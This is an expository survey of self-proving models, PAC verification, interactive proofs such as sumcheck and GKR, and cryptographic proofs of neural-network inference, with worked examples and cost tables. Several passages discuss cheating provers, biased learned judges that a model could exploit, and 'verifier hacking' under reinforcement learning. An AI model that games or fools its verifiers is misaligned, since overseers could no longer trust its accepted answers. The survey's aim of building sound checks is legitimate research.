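# How far self-proving models and PAC verification reach beyond toy tasks

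## The verifier that self-proving models and PAC verification require

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources checks a claim made by a far more powerful prover, which it has no reason to trust. The verifier asks the prover questions about the claim, then accepts or rejects it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea to computer science in the 1980s.

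Two lines of research bring this arrangement to machine learning. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed checking program that the answer is correct. PAC verification lets someone with little data confirm that a whole trained model from an untrusted source is close to the best of its kind. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of what it means to learn from examples.) In both cases the guarantee comes from the verifier and holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. The reach of either framework therefore depends on how many useful tasks have a suitable verifier.

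### Answers that come with a proof

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, start with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that average doesn't tell him whether this answer is correct. Gozon and Tian (2026), in *Self-Proving LLMs*, their notes on an MIT lecture, compare this to a patient who knows that a procedure kills one person in a hundred but mostly wants to know whether they will survive it. Bob could ask the model for an explanation, but a model can explain a wrong answer persuasively. Amit and colleagues instead propose training the model to prove each answer to a program. Their paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

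The definitions begin with a ground truth F*, a function that gives the correct output F*(x) for every input x. The prover sends an output y. Over some number of rounds the verifier V sends a question and receives a reply, and then V accepts or rejects. V may toss coins, and it must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It counts as a verifier for F* only if it has two properties:

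- Completeness: there is an honest prover that, for every input x, makes V accept the correct output F*(x) with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every prover, every input x and every wrong output y, V accepts with probability at most s. The number s is the soundness error.

"Every prover" includes provers with unlimited computing power that have read V's code. They can't see V's coin tosses in advance, and some proofs depend entirely on this. Gozon and Tian give the standard example, in which the prover claims that two graphs (networks of points and lines) are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. V tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover. The prover must then identify which graph V picked. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always do this. If they are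 isomorphic, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so no prover can guess correctly with probability above 1/2. One round therefore has s = 1/2, and twenty independent rounds reduce s to 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million.

Completeness and soundness are properties of the verifier V, and they hold for all inputs. A trained model can't match the honest prover on every input, so Amit and colleagues set a weaker requirement for it. They define the model's Verifiability as the probability that V accepts the model's output after questioning the model about it, for an input x drawn from a stated distribution μ. A model is β-self-proving if its Verifiability is at least β.

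Let c be the probability that the model's output is correct. The probability that the output is correct and V accepts it is at most c. The probability that the output is wrong and V accepts it is at most s(1 − c), and so at most s. Adding these gives β ≤ c + s, so c ≥ β − s. For example, a model that proves 96% of its answers to a verifier with a soundness error of 1% is right on at least 95% of inputs.

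That bound is still an average, but Bob needs to know what he can conclude from a single answer. If 42 is wrong, V rejects it with probability at least 1 − s, whatever the question and whichever model produced it. A rejection tells him less, since the model may have found the right answer but failed to prove it. The value s limits the chance that a given wrong answer passes, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A model that was always wrong could still pass with frequency up to s, and every answer V accepted from it would be false. A user therefore wants s to be tiny compared with the model's success rate, which usually takes little computation to achieve if V can repeat its test with fresh randomness.

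### A greatest common divisor, checked in full

In the lecture slides *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. The input is the pair (92, 78), and the correct answer is their greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 2 and sends the pair (−11, 13) as its proof.

An honest prover can find that pair with Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. For 92 and 78, the steps are 92 = 1·78 + 14, 78 = 5·14 + 8, 14 = 1·8 + 6, and 8 = 1·6 + 2. Since 2 divides 6 exactly, the greatest common divisor is 2. Working backwards through these equations gives 2 = −11·92 + 13·78.

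The verifier does none of this. It takes the claimed answer y and the pair (z₁, z₂) and checks that

z₁·92 + z₂·78 = y,

and that y divides both 92 and 78. Here −11·92 is −1012 and 13·78 is 1014, which sum to 2. And 92 is 2·46, while 78 is 2·39. V accepts.

No false answer can pass. Let g be the true GCD. Since g divides both numbers, it divides any sum of their multiples. The equation shows that y is such a sum, so y is a multiple of g. The two divisions show that y is a common divisor, so y is no larger than g. The only positive multiple of g that is no larger than g is g itself, so y = g.

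A cheating prover might submit 1, 4 or −2 as the GCD of 92 and 78. The answer 1 divides both numbers, but no pair satisfies the equation, because every sum of multiples of 92 and 78 is even. The answer 4 satisfies the equation with the pair (−22, 26), but it does not divide 78. The answer −2 divides both numbers and satisfies the equation with the pair (11, −13), so it is ruled out only by the requirement that the answer be positive. Amit and colleagues enforce this by taking y from the whole numbers between 1 and 10,000. If the program omitted that condition, V would no longer be sound for the GCD, though it would appear to work in any test that used ordinary answers.

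In this proof system, V sends no queries and uses no randomness, and the soundness error is zero. Data such as (−11, 13) that lets a simple program confirm an answer is called a certificate. V only does two multiplications, one addition and two divisions with remainder, however many steps Euclid's algorithm needs. This saves little computation, because Euclid's algorithm is also fast, and nobody needs an untrusted machine to run it. Amit and colleagues chose the task to test whether a small transformer could learn to supply proofs as well as answers, and it did so for up to 96% of inputs.

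### Models that come with a proof

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026), another set of slides from the same MIT course, introduces the second framework with the example of a sale. A seller claims to have collected plenty of good data and trained a good model on it. The model gets 80% of a validation set right, and the price is $1,000,000. Whether the buyer should accept depends on how accurate a model could have been. The seller has done the job if no model of that kind could do better than 81%, but the buyer is overpaying for poor work if a competent competitor would reach 95%.

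Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a definition. Let D be the unknown distribution from which labelled examples (x, y) come. The error L_D(h) of a hypothesis h, which is a candidate model, is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh example. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of functions from which the learner chooses, and let Opt_H be the lowest error that functions in H can achieve (strictly, can approach). The buyer is the verifier and the seller the prover. After their exchange the verifier either rejects or outputs a hypothesis h, and what it wants is

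L_D(h) ≤ Opt_H + ε,

where ε is the shortfall that the buyer will tolerate. Completeness requires that with an honest prover the verifier outputs such an h with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness requires that with *any* prover, however powerful, the verifier either rejects or outputs such an h, again with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ does the work that s does for a self-proving model.

The buyer can easily estimate one side of the inequality, L_D(h), by running the model on a modest random sample and counting mistakes. If the buyer also knows that some function in H is perfect, then Opt_H is zero and this estimate is enough to check the inequality. Usually nobody knows this, and estimating Opt_H means ruling out a better function anywhere in a large class. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a hypothesis with 15% error could be very good or very poor for its class, and it may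 be hard to tell which.

The prover can help by certifying that nothing in the class does much better. Take the class of thresholds on a line, functions that assign 0 to every point below some cut-off and 1 to every other point. The prover names two positions a ≤ b and claims that a fraction ℓ of all examples lie below a and have label 1, and that another fraction ℓ lie at b or above and have label 0. Any threshold that gets even one of the low points right has its cut-off below a, so it assigns 1 to everything from b upwards and gets all the high points wrong. Any other threshold gets all the low points wrong. Every threshold therefore errs on at least ℓ of the examples, and the verifier can check both fractions with a small random sample of its own. Like the Bézout pair, this certificate of loss may be tedious to find but is quick to check. It isn't tight, and for classes built out of such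 thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee L_D(h) ≤ 2·Opt_H + ε. A buyer offered a threshold with 15% error and a sound certificate for ℓ = 8% still knows, up to sampling error, that no other threshold could halve that error.

PAC verification certifies the quality of the trained model rather than how it was trained. Cryptographers already have general methods for proving that a remote computer ran a given program correctly, and a seller could use one to prove that the training run happened as promised. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that the buyer could still get a bad model, because the seller may have used skewed data or the training may have followed the recipe and got stuck at a bad solution. PAC verification rejects the model in either case if it falls short of the bound. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto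 (2026) similarly describe PAC verification as a way for the verifier to use less labelled data while staying protected against a prover that tries to certify a bad hypothesis.

### One answer or the average

The two guarantees protect against different things. A hypothesis that passes PAC verification with 15% error is wrong on 15% of inputs, and verification doesn't identify which ones. The guarantee is also relative to the class H. If the best function in H errs on 40% of inputs, a hypothesis that errs on 41% correctly passes with ε = 1%, but may be useless. A self-proving model can also be useless if it fails to prove most of its answers, but if s is small enough, a user can rely on the answers that V accepts.

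They also differ in the data they need. The GCD verifier needs none, because the greatest common divisor has a precise definition. The buyer's verifier needs no rule for the right label, but it does need fresh labelled examples that the seller has not tampered with. Nobody can write a function that takes a patient's records and returns whether the patient will fall ill next year, but a hospital can wait a year and record who did. PAC verification can therefore be applied to empirical prediction, where self-proving models cannot, but it does not show whether the prediction for any one patient is correct.

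### What the verifier has to be

Self-proving models and PAC verification require a verifier that is fixed before the prover starts. In the lecture notes by Gozon and Tian, it is a file of ordinary code, `verifier.py`, whose author proves completeness and soundness by hand. A learned verifier, by contrast, is a second model trained to judge answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that researchers rate such judges by average performance, which can hide systematic failures. Language-model judges agree well with human preferences overall, yet they favour answers for their position, their length or for coming from the same model, and a prover could exploit any of these biases. A program fixed in advance can still be unsound. Researchers now commonly train models against automatic checkers, but Paradise remarks that the checkers "have rarely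 been provably sound".

Checking must take fewer resources than doing the task. Amit and colleagues include this requirement because a verifier with the honest prover's resources could ignore the prover and compute F*(x) itself, which would make the definition trivial. For PAC verification the scarce resource is usually data, so a protocol is useful only if the verifier needs fewer examples, or examples that are easier to obtain, than it would need to train its own model. A proof that no real machine could produce is useless in practice, so Goldwasser and colleagues require double efficiency, meaning that the honest prover must also run in polynomial time.

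Soundness has to cover every prover, including ones that nobody has built yet. This matters in practice for training. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, one of the two training methods that Amit and colleagues propose, the model generates answers and proofs, and training reinforces whatever V accepts, including any wrong answers. Paradise lists as an open question whether a verifier that is sound only on average would still give a useful guarantee or would invite "verifier hacking". A weaker standard, already in wide practical use, requires soundness only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call proof systems that meet this standard arguments.

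The hardest condition to meet outside mathematics is that the verifier needs a formally defined ground truth. F* enters only through the proof that V is a verifier for F*, not through the formula for Verifiability, so if V formalises the wrong thing, a model can score 100% and still get every answer wrong. Amit and colleagues extend the definition to questions with several right answers and to approximate answers, such as a count of the primes below x that is off by at most a constant, but somebody still has to specify which outputs are acceptable. PAC verification relaxes this condition by using labels in place of F*, but somebody still has to choose the class H, the measure of error and the distribution D. If the labels are wrong, the verifier will certify agreement with the wrong labels.

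Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, illustrate the difficulty with a long legal contract drafted by a language model. Whether each passage is right depends on human judgement. Classical interactive proofs assume that the computation has an exact mathematical description, but a lawyer's judgement doesn't have one. Gozon and Tian use a more everyday example, a student who asks a model what to say to a professor.

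### What would settle the question

Amit and colleagues leave the question of which settings are verifiable outside the scope of their paper. Their theory applies to anything that has a verifier, which in principle includes every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a vast class. Different kinds of evidence bear on the separate question of how much of the work people want from AI systems falls inside that class, with a verifier that somebody can write and a prover that is practical to use.

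Theorems can establish that a class of problems has or lacks a sound verifier, but they may reveal little about a particular task. Software that already ships with certificates shows where engineers found a verifier worth building, as does the record of proof assistants, programs that check formal mathematical proofs step by step. Training experiments measure whether models learn to produce proofs. Experiments with learned verifiers measure how often a verifier without a soundness proof accepts wrong answers, though only under the attacks that the experimenters tried. Audits compare a formal statement with what its author meant, which no verifier does. Estimates of how much scientific and economic work admits certificates are less certain, since they depend on how the tasks were sorted. The case for using certificates to oversee systems more capable than people draws on all of this, but much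 of the case is still argument.

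## What complexity theory says can be checked

The certificate for a greatest common divisor depends on a property of whole numbers. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have worked out which classes of problems can be checked in a similar way.

### Short certificates

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, meaning data of polynomial length that a polynomial-time program can check. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of Hamiltonian paths, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. The route itself is the certificate, and a simple program can confirm that each step follows an existing link and that no point is missed or repeated. Finding the route may take an enormous search, but whether it must is the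 unresolved P versus NP question. OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, and Fortnow (2026) remarked in *Open No More* that none of them brought that question closer to an answer.

"No" answers are harder to certify. If a network has no Hamiltonian path, there is no route to write down, and Wang notes that nobody knows of a short certificate showing that no such path exists. Many useful claims have this form, for example that no input crashes a program or that no shorter schedule exists.

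### What interaction adds

Interactive proofs can handle such claims. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. In papers published in 1992, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and then Adi Shamir, proved that IP and PSPACE are the same class.

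A program that runs in polynomial time can use only a polynomial amount of memory, so PSPACE contains every problem that computers can solve quickly. It also contains NP and coNP, because a computer can try every candidate certificate in turn and reuse the same memory. Some of these computations would outlast the universe, but IP = PSPACE still provides a fast verifier for them, which is why almost any well-defined problem seems checkable.

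The proof turns a logical formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, replacing "x and y" with the product xy, and replacing "not x" with 1 − x. The polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its values over all possible inputs counts the solutions. "There is no solution" then becomes the claim that this sum is zero. The sum has exponentially many terms, so the verifier needs a way to check the claim without adding them up.

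### The sumcheck protocol, worked by hand

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a claimed sum without adding every term itself. In a small example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and the arithmetic is mod 101, so counting returns to 0 after 100. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 4 over all choices of x₁ and x₂ from 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true. A verifier could add four numbers itself, but the same steps work for a polynomial in 100 variables, where the sum has about 10³⁰ terms.

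1. The prover leaves x₁ as an unknown X and sums over x₂ only. Since g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X, it sends 4X. The verifier checks that this is a straight line and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum: 0 + 4 = 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number, 7. The prover's line gives 4·7 = 28, so the claim is now that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 28.
3. The prover sends g(7, X) = 7 + 14X. The verifier checks the values at 0 and 1 again: 7 + 21 = 28.
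4. The verifier picks another random number, 5. The prover's line gives 7 + 70 = 77. The verifier computes g(7, 5) = 7 + 2·7·5 = 77 for itself and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. The true line 4X would fail the first check, so the prover must send a different line, such as 5X. The lines 5X and 4X agree only at 0. The verifier picks 7, so the prover must now defend the false claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 35. It might send 14 + 7X, which passes the next check because 14 + 21 = 35. But this line agrees with the true one, 7 + 14X, only at 1. The verifier picks 5, gets 49 from the prover's line and 77 from g, and rejects.

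No other strategy does much better. If the claim is false, the prover has to send a wrong line, and two different lines mod 101 agree at no more than one of the 101 points. The prover therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of going undetected in each round, and a false claim passes both rounds with probability at most 2/101, just under 2%. More computing power doesn't help, because the prover has to send each line before it learns the random number.

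Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved the general bound in the proof assistant Isabelle. The bound is the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial, divided by the number of values the verifier can pick from. They use the total degree, which is 2 here because of the term x₁x₂, and that gives 4/101. As they point out, the highest degree in any single variable also works and gives a tighter bound, here 2/101. With a prime near 2⁶¹ in place of 101, the tighter bound falls below one in 10¹⁸.

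In the last step, the verifier evaluates g at (7, 5), which is not one of the four points in the sum. It can do so only because it has a formula for g. If the values of g came from a person or a database that could answer only for zeros and ones, the verifier could not do this check. Fortnow notes that the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativise, meaning it does not carry over to computations that query an oracle.

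### What the honest prover pays

IP = PSPACE guarantees that an honest prover exists but doesn't limit how long that prover takes. For a general polynomial in 100 variables, the honest prover in sumcheck has to add up the roughly 10³⁰ terms that the verifier avoids adding. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the prover's running time in the original protocols as at least 2^(c · S log S), where S is the memory the computation uses and c is a constant. If c is 1, a program with a thousand bits of memory would need a prover that takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, even if the program itself finishes in a second.

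In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover runs in time polynomial in T, the time the computation itself takes. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum started this line of work with a protocol called GKR, which they first presented in 2008 and describe in *Delegating Computation* (2017). GKR treats a computation as a circuit made of layers of additions and multiplications, with each layer feeding the next. Sumcheck reduces a claim about the output layer to a claim about the layer before it, and the prover and verifier repeat this until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier already has. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, not with the number of operations in each, so GKR suits wide, shallow computations such as multiplying large matrices. If every step of a computation depends on the previous one, the circuit has about as many layers as the computation has steps,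 and the verifier saves no work.

Long sequential computations need another method. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) starts from a simple protocol that almost works. The prover sends the state of the machine halfway through the computation, and the verifier picks one half at random to examine. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains, which the verifier checks itself. A million steps take 20 rounds, and the prover does little more than run the program. But a dishonest prover can confine its lie to one half each time, and the verifier picks that half with probability 1/2 per round, so it catches the prover about once in a million attempts.

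*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) also cuts the computation into segments, but it verifies many segments together with much less work than verifying each one separately. Its protocol covers polynomial-time computations that use little memory. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) extended the range of running times, and Chen, Hong and colleagues extended it again in June 2026, to computations that take up to n^O(log n) steps on an input of length n. For n = 1,000 that is on the order of 10³⁰ steps, which is more than anyone will run, so in theory the prover's work no longer rules out any practical low-memory computation. The verifier's time still grows with the memory used, so these protocols help less with programs that need a lot of memory.

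| Proof system | Computations covered | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | memory S, any running time | exponential in S log S | polynomial in S and n | every prover |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | regular circuits with D layers | polynomial in T | D times a power of log T, plus about n | every prover |
| Reingold and colleagues | time T, memory S | polynomial in T | T^σ times a power of S, plus about n, for any fixed σ > 0 | every prover |
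| Chen, Hong and colleagues | time T, memory S | polynomial in T | polynomial in S and 2^√(log T) | every prover |
| Kilian | time T, any memory, secret inputs allowed | polynomial in T | a power of log T, plus about n | provers that cannot break a hash function |

### Giving up soundness against unlimited provers

The last row of the table is an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Joe Kilian's 1992 construction uses a theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs. An honest prover can rewrite any proof in a longer form in which any error would show up almost everywhere, so a verifier who reads a few random places will very probably find it. The prover keeps the long proof and sends the verifier only a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. The verifier then asks to see a few random places, and the fingerprint stops the prover from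 changing the proof to suit the questions. In 1994, Silvio Micali removed the need for the verifier's questions by using the hash function to choose the places, so the prover can send a single short message that anyone can check later.

Kilian's verifier does almost no work beyond reading the input, however much memory or however many layers the computation uses. The prover can also use data that the verifier never sees, such as the weights of a private model. Engineers call the descendants of these two systems SNARGs or SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments". Chen, Hong and colleagues note that many blockchain applications use them.

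In exchange, soundness rests on an unproved assumption. Kilian's system needs a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. A prover that could find such pairs could alter its proof after seeing the questions and get false claims accepted. For computations with limited memory, Rothblum's argument system needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers regard their existence as close to the least they can assume.

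Proof systems have also had mistakes in their design and code. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several. The public setup of one proof system contained surplus data, which made the system insecure and affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. In another case, a published description left some values out of the hash that replaces the verifier's questions, and several implementations inherited the flaw. A soundness theorem covers the protocol as specified, so the program that runs it also needs checking.

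### Proofs about neural networks

A forward pass, which runs a neural network once from input to output, consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so it suits methods built on sumcheck. In a proof of inference, the model's provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider then proves that the committed model produced a given output from a given input. A customer can use this proof to confirm that the provider has not substituted a cheaper model.

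Researchers have produced cryptographic proofs of inference for language models of moderate size, but the process is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM (2024) on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a 183-kilobyte proof, which a verifier could check in 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and multiplies this by the number of tokens (word fragments) to estimate about 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token text. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for text that already exists, because a single forward pass over the text gives the model's prediction at every position, so one proof could in principle cover all of it.

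The fastest recent figures come from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026). *zkLLMPoT* puts the proving time for a pass over 512 tokens at 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and verification at under half a second. These totals add up separately timed operations on synthetic data, and some of the costs are interpolated, so a complete run could take longer. The prover also has to commit to the weights once, which takes roughly another two minutes or more per billion parameters. The same graphics processor could run the pass without a proof in a fraction of a second. With this much overhead, a company that serves millions of requests could do spot checks but could not prove every answer.

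| System | Model | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference* | | | |
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 s per pass |
| zkLLM, in *DiFR* | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 s per pass |
| General-purpose compiler, in *DiFR* | Llama 2 | 7 billion | about 2,646 s per token |
| *Loss of a trained model* | | | |
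| Liang and colleagues | four language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s per 512 tokens |
| Liang and colleagues | language model | 13 billion | 131 s per 512 tokens |
| *Training* | | | |
| Kaizen, in Liang and colleagues | image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s per training step |
| ZKAudit, in Liang and colleagues | image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 s per training step |

Two other designs speed up proving. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once and the slowest layer determines the total time. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to every intermediate value in milliseconds and opens only those along a path through the network. Its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and a verifier that inspects one path can miss an error elsewhere.

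Proving training is much harder. A proof of training shows that a model resulted from running a stated algorithm on committed data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. At Kaizen's 882 seconds per step, a run of 100,000 steps would need almost three years of proving, for a network about a thousand times smaller than the language models above. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, proves an update in under a second on a network of similar size. Even so, nobody seems to have come close to proving the training of a large language model.

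Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the training run out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on those texts. Because the weights are fixed before the texts are chosen, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. In PAC verification terms, the proof establishes the model's error on a sample without revealing the weights, but it doesn't establish how that error compares with that of the best model in the class.

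Most of these systems also prove something slightly different from what the network computes. Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which are approximate, while the proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the systems usually prove a rounded version of the network. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) object that this gives no direct guarantee about the exact output. They adapted GKR so that both parties can compute approximately. Their verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claim is within a small distance of the exact result, and with high probability rejects any claim that is further away than a second, larger distance. So far the result is theoretical, with no reported timings.

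### The program that ran and the answer it gave

All these proofs concern the execution of a program. In *State of the Art Report*, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from program verification, which checks a program against a specification of what it should do. In verifiable computation, the program is given, and the proof shows that the prover's result is the program's output.

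A proof of inference would show Bob that a particular model answered 42 to his algebra question. The provider could have proved an answer of 41 just as easily if the model had given it, so the proof would protect Bob against a dishonest provider but not against a mistaken model.

A proof of execution establishes the answer when someone has already shown that the program computes the ground truth F*. For example, Euclid's algorithm is known to be correct, so a GKR proof that it returned 2 on the input (92, 78) also proves that the greatest common divisor is 2. This way, a self-proving model could in principle handle any task with a known correct algorithm that the proof system covers. It could also handle problems in NP, where the prover may find the certificate by any method, including a neural network's guess. Neither route works for the model's own forward pass, because nobody has shown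 that a language model's weights compute the right answers to algebra questions, let alone medical ones.

Proving takes much less computation than it did in 2022, when Woodcock and colleagues judged that the prover's overhead confined working systems to fairly small computations. The overhead will probably keep falling, and each improvement will make more programs worth proving. But the theorems also require the verifier to have a formal description of the computation, such as a circuit, a program or a polynomial that it can evaluate at (7, 5). Mathematics and software often provide such a description, but judgements like the lawyer's reading of a contract have none, so these proof systems don't apply to them, however efficient proving becomes.

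## Whether PAC verification applies to neural networks

PAC verification needs labelled examples instead of a program known to be correct, so it might cover image classifiers and medical predictors, many of which are neural networks. A protocol for verifying a neural network would have to convince a buyer that no other network with the same architecture does much better, and it would have to do so with less data than the buyer would need to train a network.

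### Zero error and the best possible error

Checking a model is easy if some function in the class makes no errors. Goldwasser and colleagues then have the verifier run the seller's model on random examples and accept if it gets at most a fraction 0.9ε of them wrong. This takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large the class is. Learning a good function takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can give a single point either label but can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Ignoring constant factors, d = 10⁸ and ε = 0.05 give 400 examples for checking and 2 billion for learning.

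The same test is also enough in some cases where no function is perfect. An error rate can't be below zero, so any model with an error of at most ε is within ε of the best. A buyer who will accept a model up to 5 percentage points worse than the best, and who reliably measures an error of 3%, needs no proof from the seller.

Otherwise the verifier has to find out the lowest error that any function in the class can achieve. Doing this from data alone means estimating the error of every function in the class at once. The standard method needs on the order of d/ε² examples, or 4·10¹⁰ for the same d and ε. Learning takes about as many, so the verifier could train its own model with the same amount of data.

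A prover can reduce this number for some classes. Goldwasser and colleagues extended their certificate for a single threshold to functions made of d thresholds, each on its own stretch of the line. The prover sends d certificates, which together describe how often the data falls in each of 2d regions with the stated label. Testing whether a source matches a fully described distribution of this kind takes only about √d samples, far fewer than estimating each region separately. Without a prover, learning to the weaker guarantee of 2·Opt + ε still takes about d examples, so the weaker guarantee doesn't explain the saving. Deciding whether the best error in the class is high or low also takes about d examples without a prover.

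### The smallest number of examples a verifier needs

The saving can't be much larger than that. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) proves that, for any hypothesis class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must work for every distribution needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples.

The proof takes d points that the class can label in every possible way and compares two situations. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss, so every function is wrong half the time. In the second, each point has a preferred label that comes up, say, 55% of the time, so the function that picks all the preferred labels is wrong only 45% of the time. A cheating prover in the second situation can behave exactly as an honest prover would in the first, so the verifier has to use its own examples to tell the two situations apart.

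The verifier learns nothing from a point it has seen only once, because it doesn't know which label is more likely there. Two examples at the same point have matching labels 50% of the time in the first situation and 50.5% of the time in the second (0.55² + 0.45²). With d = 10⁸, 4 million examples contain about 80,000 such pairs. The second situation produces about 400 extra matches, against random variation of about 140, which is just enough to notice. With 400,000 examples, there would be only about 800 pairs and four extra matches, too few to distinguish from random variation.

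Mutreja and Shafer also gave a protocol that needs only about √d examples, for functions that assign 1 to the points inside d intervals on a line and 0 elsewhere. The prover cuts the line into about d/ε cells that each hold an equal share of the data, and sends a description of how the data and labels are distributed across them. The verifier tests this description against its own examples, then uses it to compute the best union of intervals without further data. The coarse description is good enough because d intervals have only 2d endpoints, so at most 2d cells contain an endpoint, and together those cells hold about a 2ε fraction of the data.

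The verifier in this protocol uses on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. For 1,000 intervals and ε = 0.05, that is about 57,000, compared with 400,000 for learning. The honest prover uses on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples, times a logarithmic factor, or more than 160 billion in this case. The buyer therefore needs less data only if the seller has vastly more than it takes to train the model.

For some classes, verification needs almost as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one by choosing functions at random from those that assign 0 to exactly half of a set of about d² points. They considered data in which every label is 1, so each function is wrong on the half it labels 0. The best function is the one whose wrong half comes up least often in the data, and the verifier must learn a great deal about how often different points come up to identify it. This takes on the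 order of d examples, however much the prover helps, which is within a logarithmic factor of the number needed for learning. Nobody seems to have shown whether neural networks behave more like unions of intervals or this class.

### The bounds for a network

The VC dimension of a neural network depends on its size and depth. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and Liaw, 2017) gives bounds for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most on the order of WL·log W, and some networks reach the order of WL·log(W/L). For networks with one hidden layer of n units, *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives a VC dimension of exactly n + 1 if the input is a single number, and on the order of n·log n if the input has four or more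 coordinates.

A ReLU network with 10 million weights in 10 layers, which is small by current standards, has WL = 10⁸. Dropping the logarithm and constants gives the d = 10⁸ used above. Learning such a network to within ε = 0.05 on any distribution would take about 4·10¹⁰ examples, and checking it would take at least 4·10⁶. Few hospitals could label 4 million cases, but a large company could, so the lower bound alone doesn't make verification impractical.

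Both figures are for the worst possible distribution, and networks often learn real tasks from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests. Bun and colleagues proved a lower bound that accounts for the distribution by using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match coin-toss labels on m random data points. The value is 1 if the class can match any labels perfectly, and close to 0 if it does little better than chance. If the value exceeds 4ε and m is large enough, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m examples. This holds even if the honest prover only has to succeed on one known distribution of inputs, as long as no prover can cheat on any other. For example, if networks of some shape can memorise coin-toss labels on a million images, the verifier in any such protocol needs at least about 1,000 examples. This is far fewer than 4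 million, but it is also only a lower bound, and someone would still have to find a protocol that comes near it.

### The classes that have protocols

Some protocols let the verifier use data that is easier to get, rather than less data. Any function on strings of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Functions that need only a few parities are called Fourier-sparse. Finding the right parities from noisy random examples is so hard that cryptographers base encryption schemes on it, but it is feasible for a learner who can choose inputs and ask for their labels.

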